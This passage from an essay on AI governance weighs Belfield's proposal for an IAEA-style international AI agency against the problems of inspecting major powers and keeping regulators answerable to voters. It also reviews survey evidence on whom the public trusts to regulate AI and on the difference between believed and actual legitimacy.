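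Critics of the idea argue that governments do not agree about the danger, that software is harder to track than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. He adds that training a frontier model takes enormous buildings full of chips, which are hard to hide. By 2030 a single training run might use five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. He admits that his proposals would make much less sense if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power.

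The IAEA would also be a difficult model to copy because an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that the IAEA mostly leaves alone. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, are among the five countries that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers. They accept IAEA inspections only at sites they choose to make available, and each can veto action in the Security Council. Belfield also wants his agency both to promote AI and to keep it safe, although Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it had both jobs.

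An international inspector is also further from voters than a national evaluator. In the United States, voters elect a President and Congress, who give power to a Secretary, who employs an evaluator. In an international system, voters choose a government that sends a diplomat to a board, which appoints a director, who employs the inspector. A voter who thought an inspection was careless would have to make it an issue in a national election, and her government would then have to persuade most of the other members. In a General Conference like the IAEA's, Malta, with half a million people, has the same vote as India, with more than a billion. Citizens of a dictatorship have no vote, so their ambassador's decisions do not come from them.

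Belfield mentions another design, by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies. The international bodies for aviation and shipping work roughly this way. Each public would keep its own regulator and the power to replace it, and the international body would check that no country was lenient at its neighbours' expense. This would shorten the chain of delegation, but Kenyans would have no say over a model that an American regulator approved unless Kenya could refuse to recognise the approval.

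An international chain of delegation can still be better than none. A national regulator in a country without frontier developers may be fully answerable to its voters but unable to stop any model. If the country joins an international agency, its voters have a smaller share of control, but the agency might have some effect.

### Whom people trust with AI

Surveys suggest that people prefer independent regulators to companies. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, reported a survey of about 4,000 adults in Britain. The most popular answer, chosen by 41%, was that an independent regulator should be most responsible for making sure that people use AI safely. People aged 18 to 24 most often chose the companies that develop AI. In a 2025 follow-up, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product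 that posed a risk of serious harm.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 Americans and found that 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed separately also had little or no confidence in the government, and more than half had little or no confidence in companies.

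People may trust their own government more than a foreign one. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. An international agency led by the United States and China, which have the strongest AI developers, would therefore start with low public trust.

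This evidence predates the hacking incidents and government interventions of 2026, so opinions may have changed. A person who chooses an "independent regulator" may want independence from companies, politicians, or both. The British surveys also did not present a trade-off, such as losing the chance to vote out whoever made a bad decision.

Better surveys would not settle whether a regulator has the right to decide. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) distinguish sociological legitimacy, which is whether people believe a body has the right to rule, from normative legitimacy, which is whether it has that right. People can be wrong in either direction. Passengers trusted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, though few of them knew how much of the certification work Boeing had done itself. If a majority came to trust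 one AI company completely, that would not entitle the company to decide how much danger everybody else must accept. Likewise, Americans' doubts about their government's competence do not show that Congress lacks the right to regulate AI.

Trust is still useful. People are more likely to obey a regulator they trust, and Tucker thinks that a system people accept as legitimate can survive its own mistakes. But people also have less reason to scrutinize a regulator they trust, which is harmless only if someone else is scrutinizing it. The public might trust an agency that kept its tests secret and applied a limit no legislator had voted for, and so be content with decisions it did not control.
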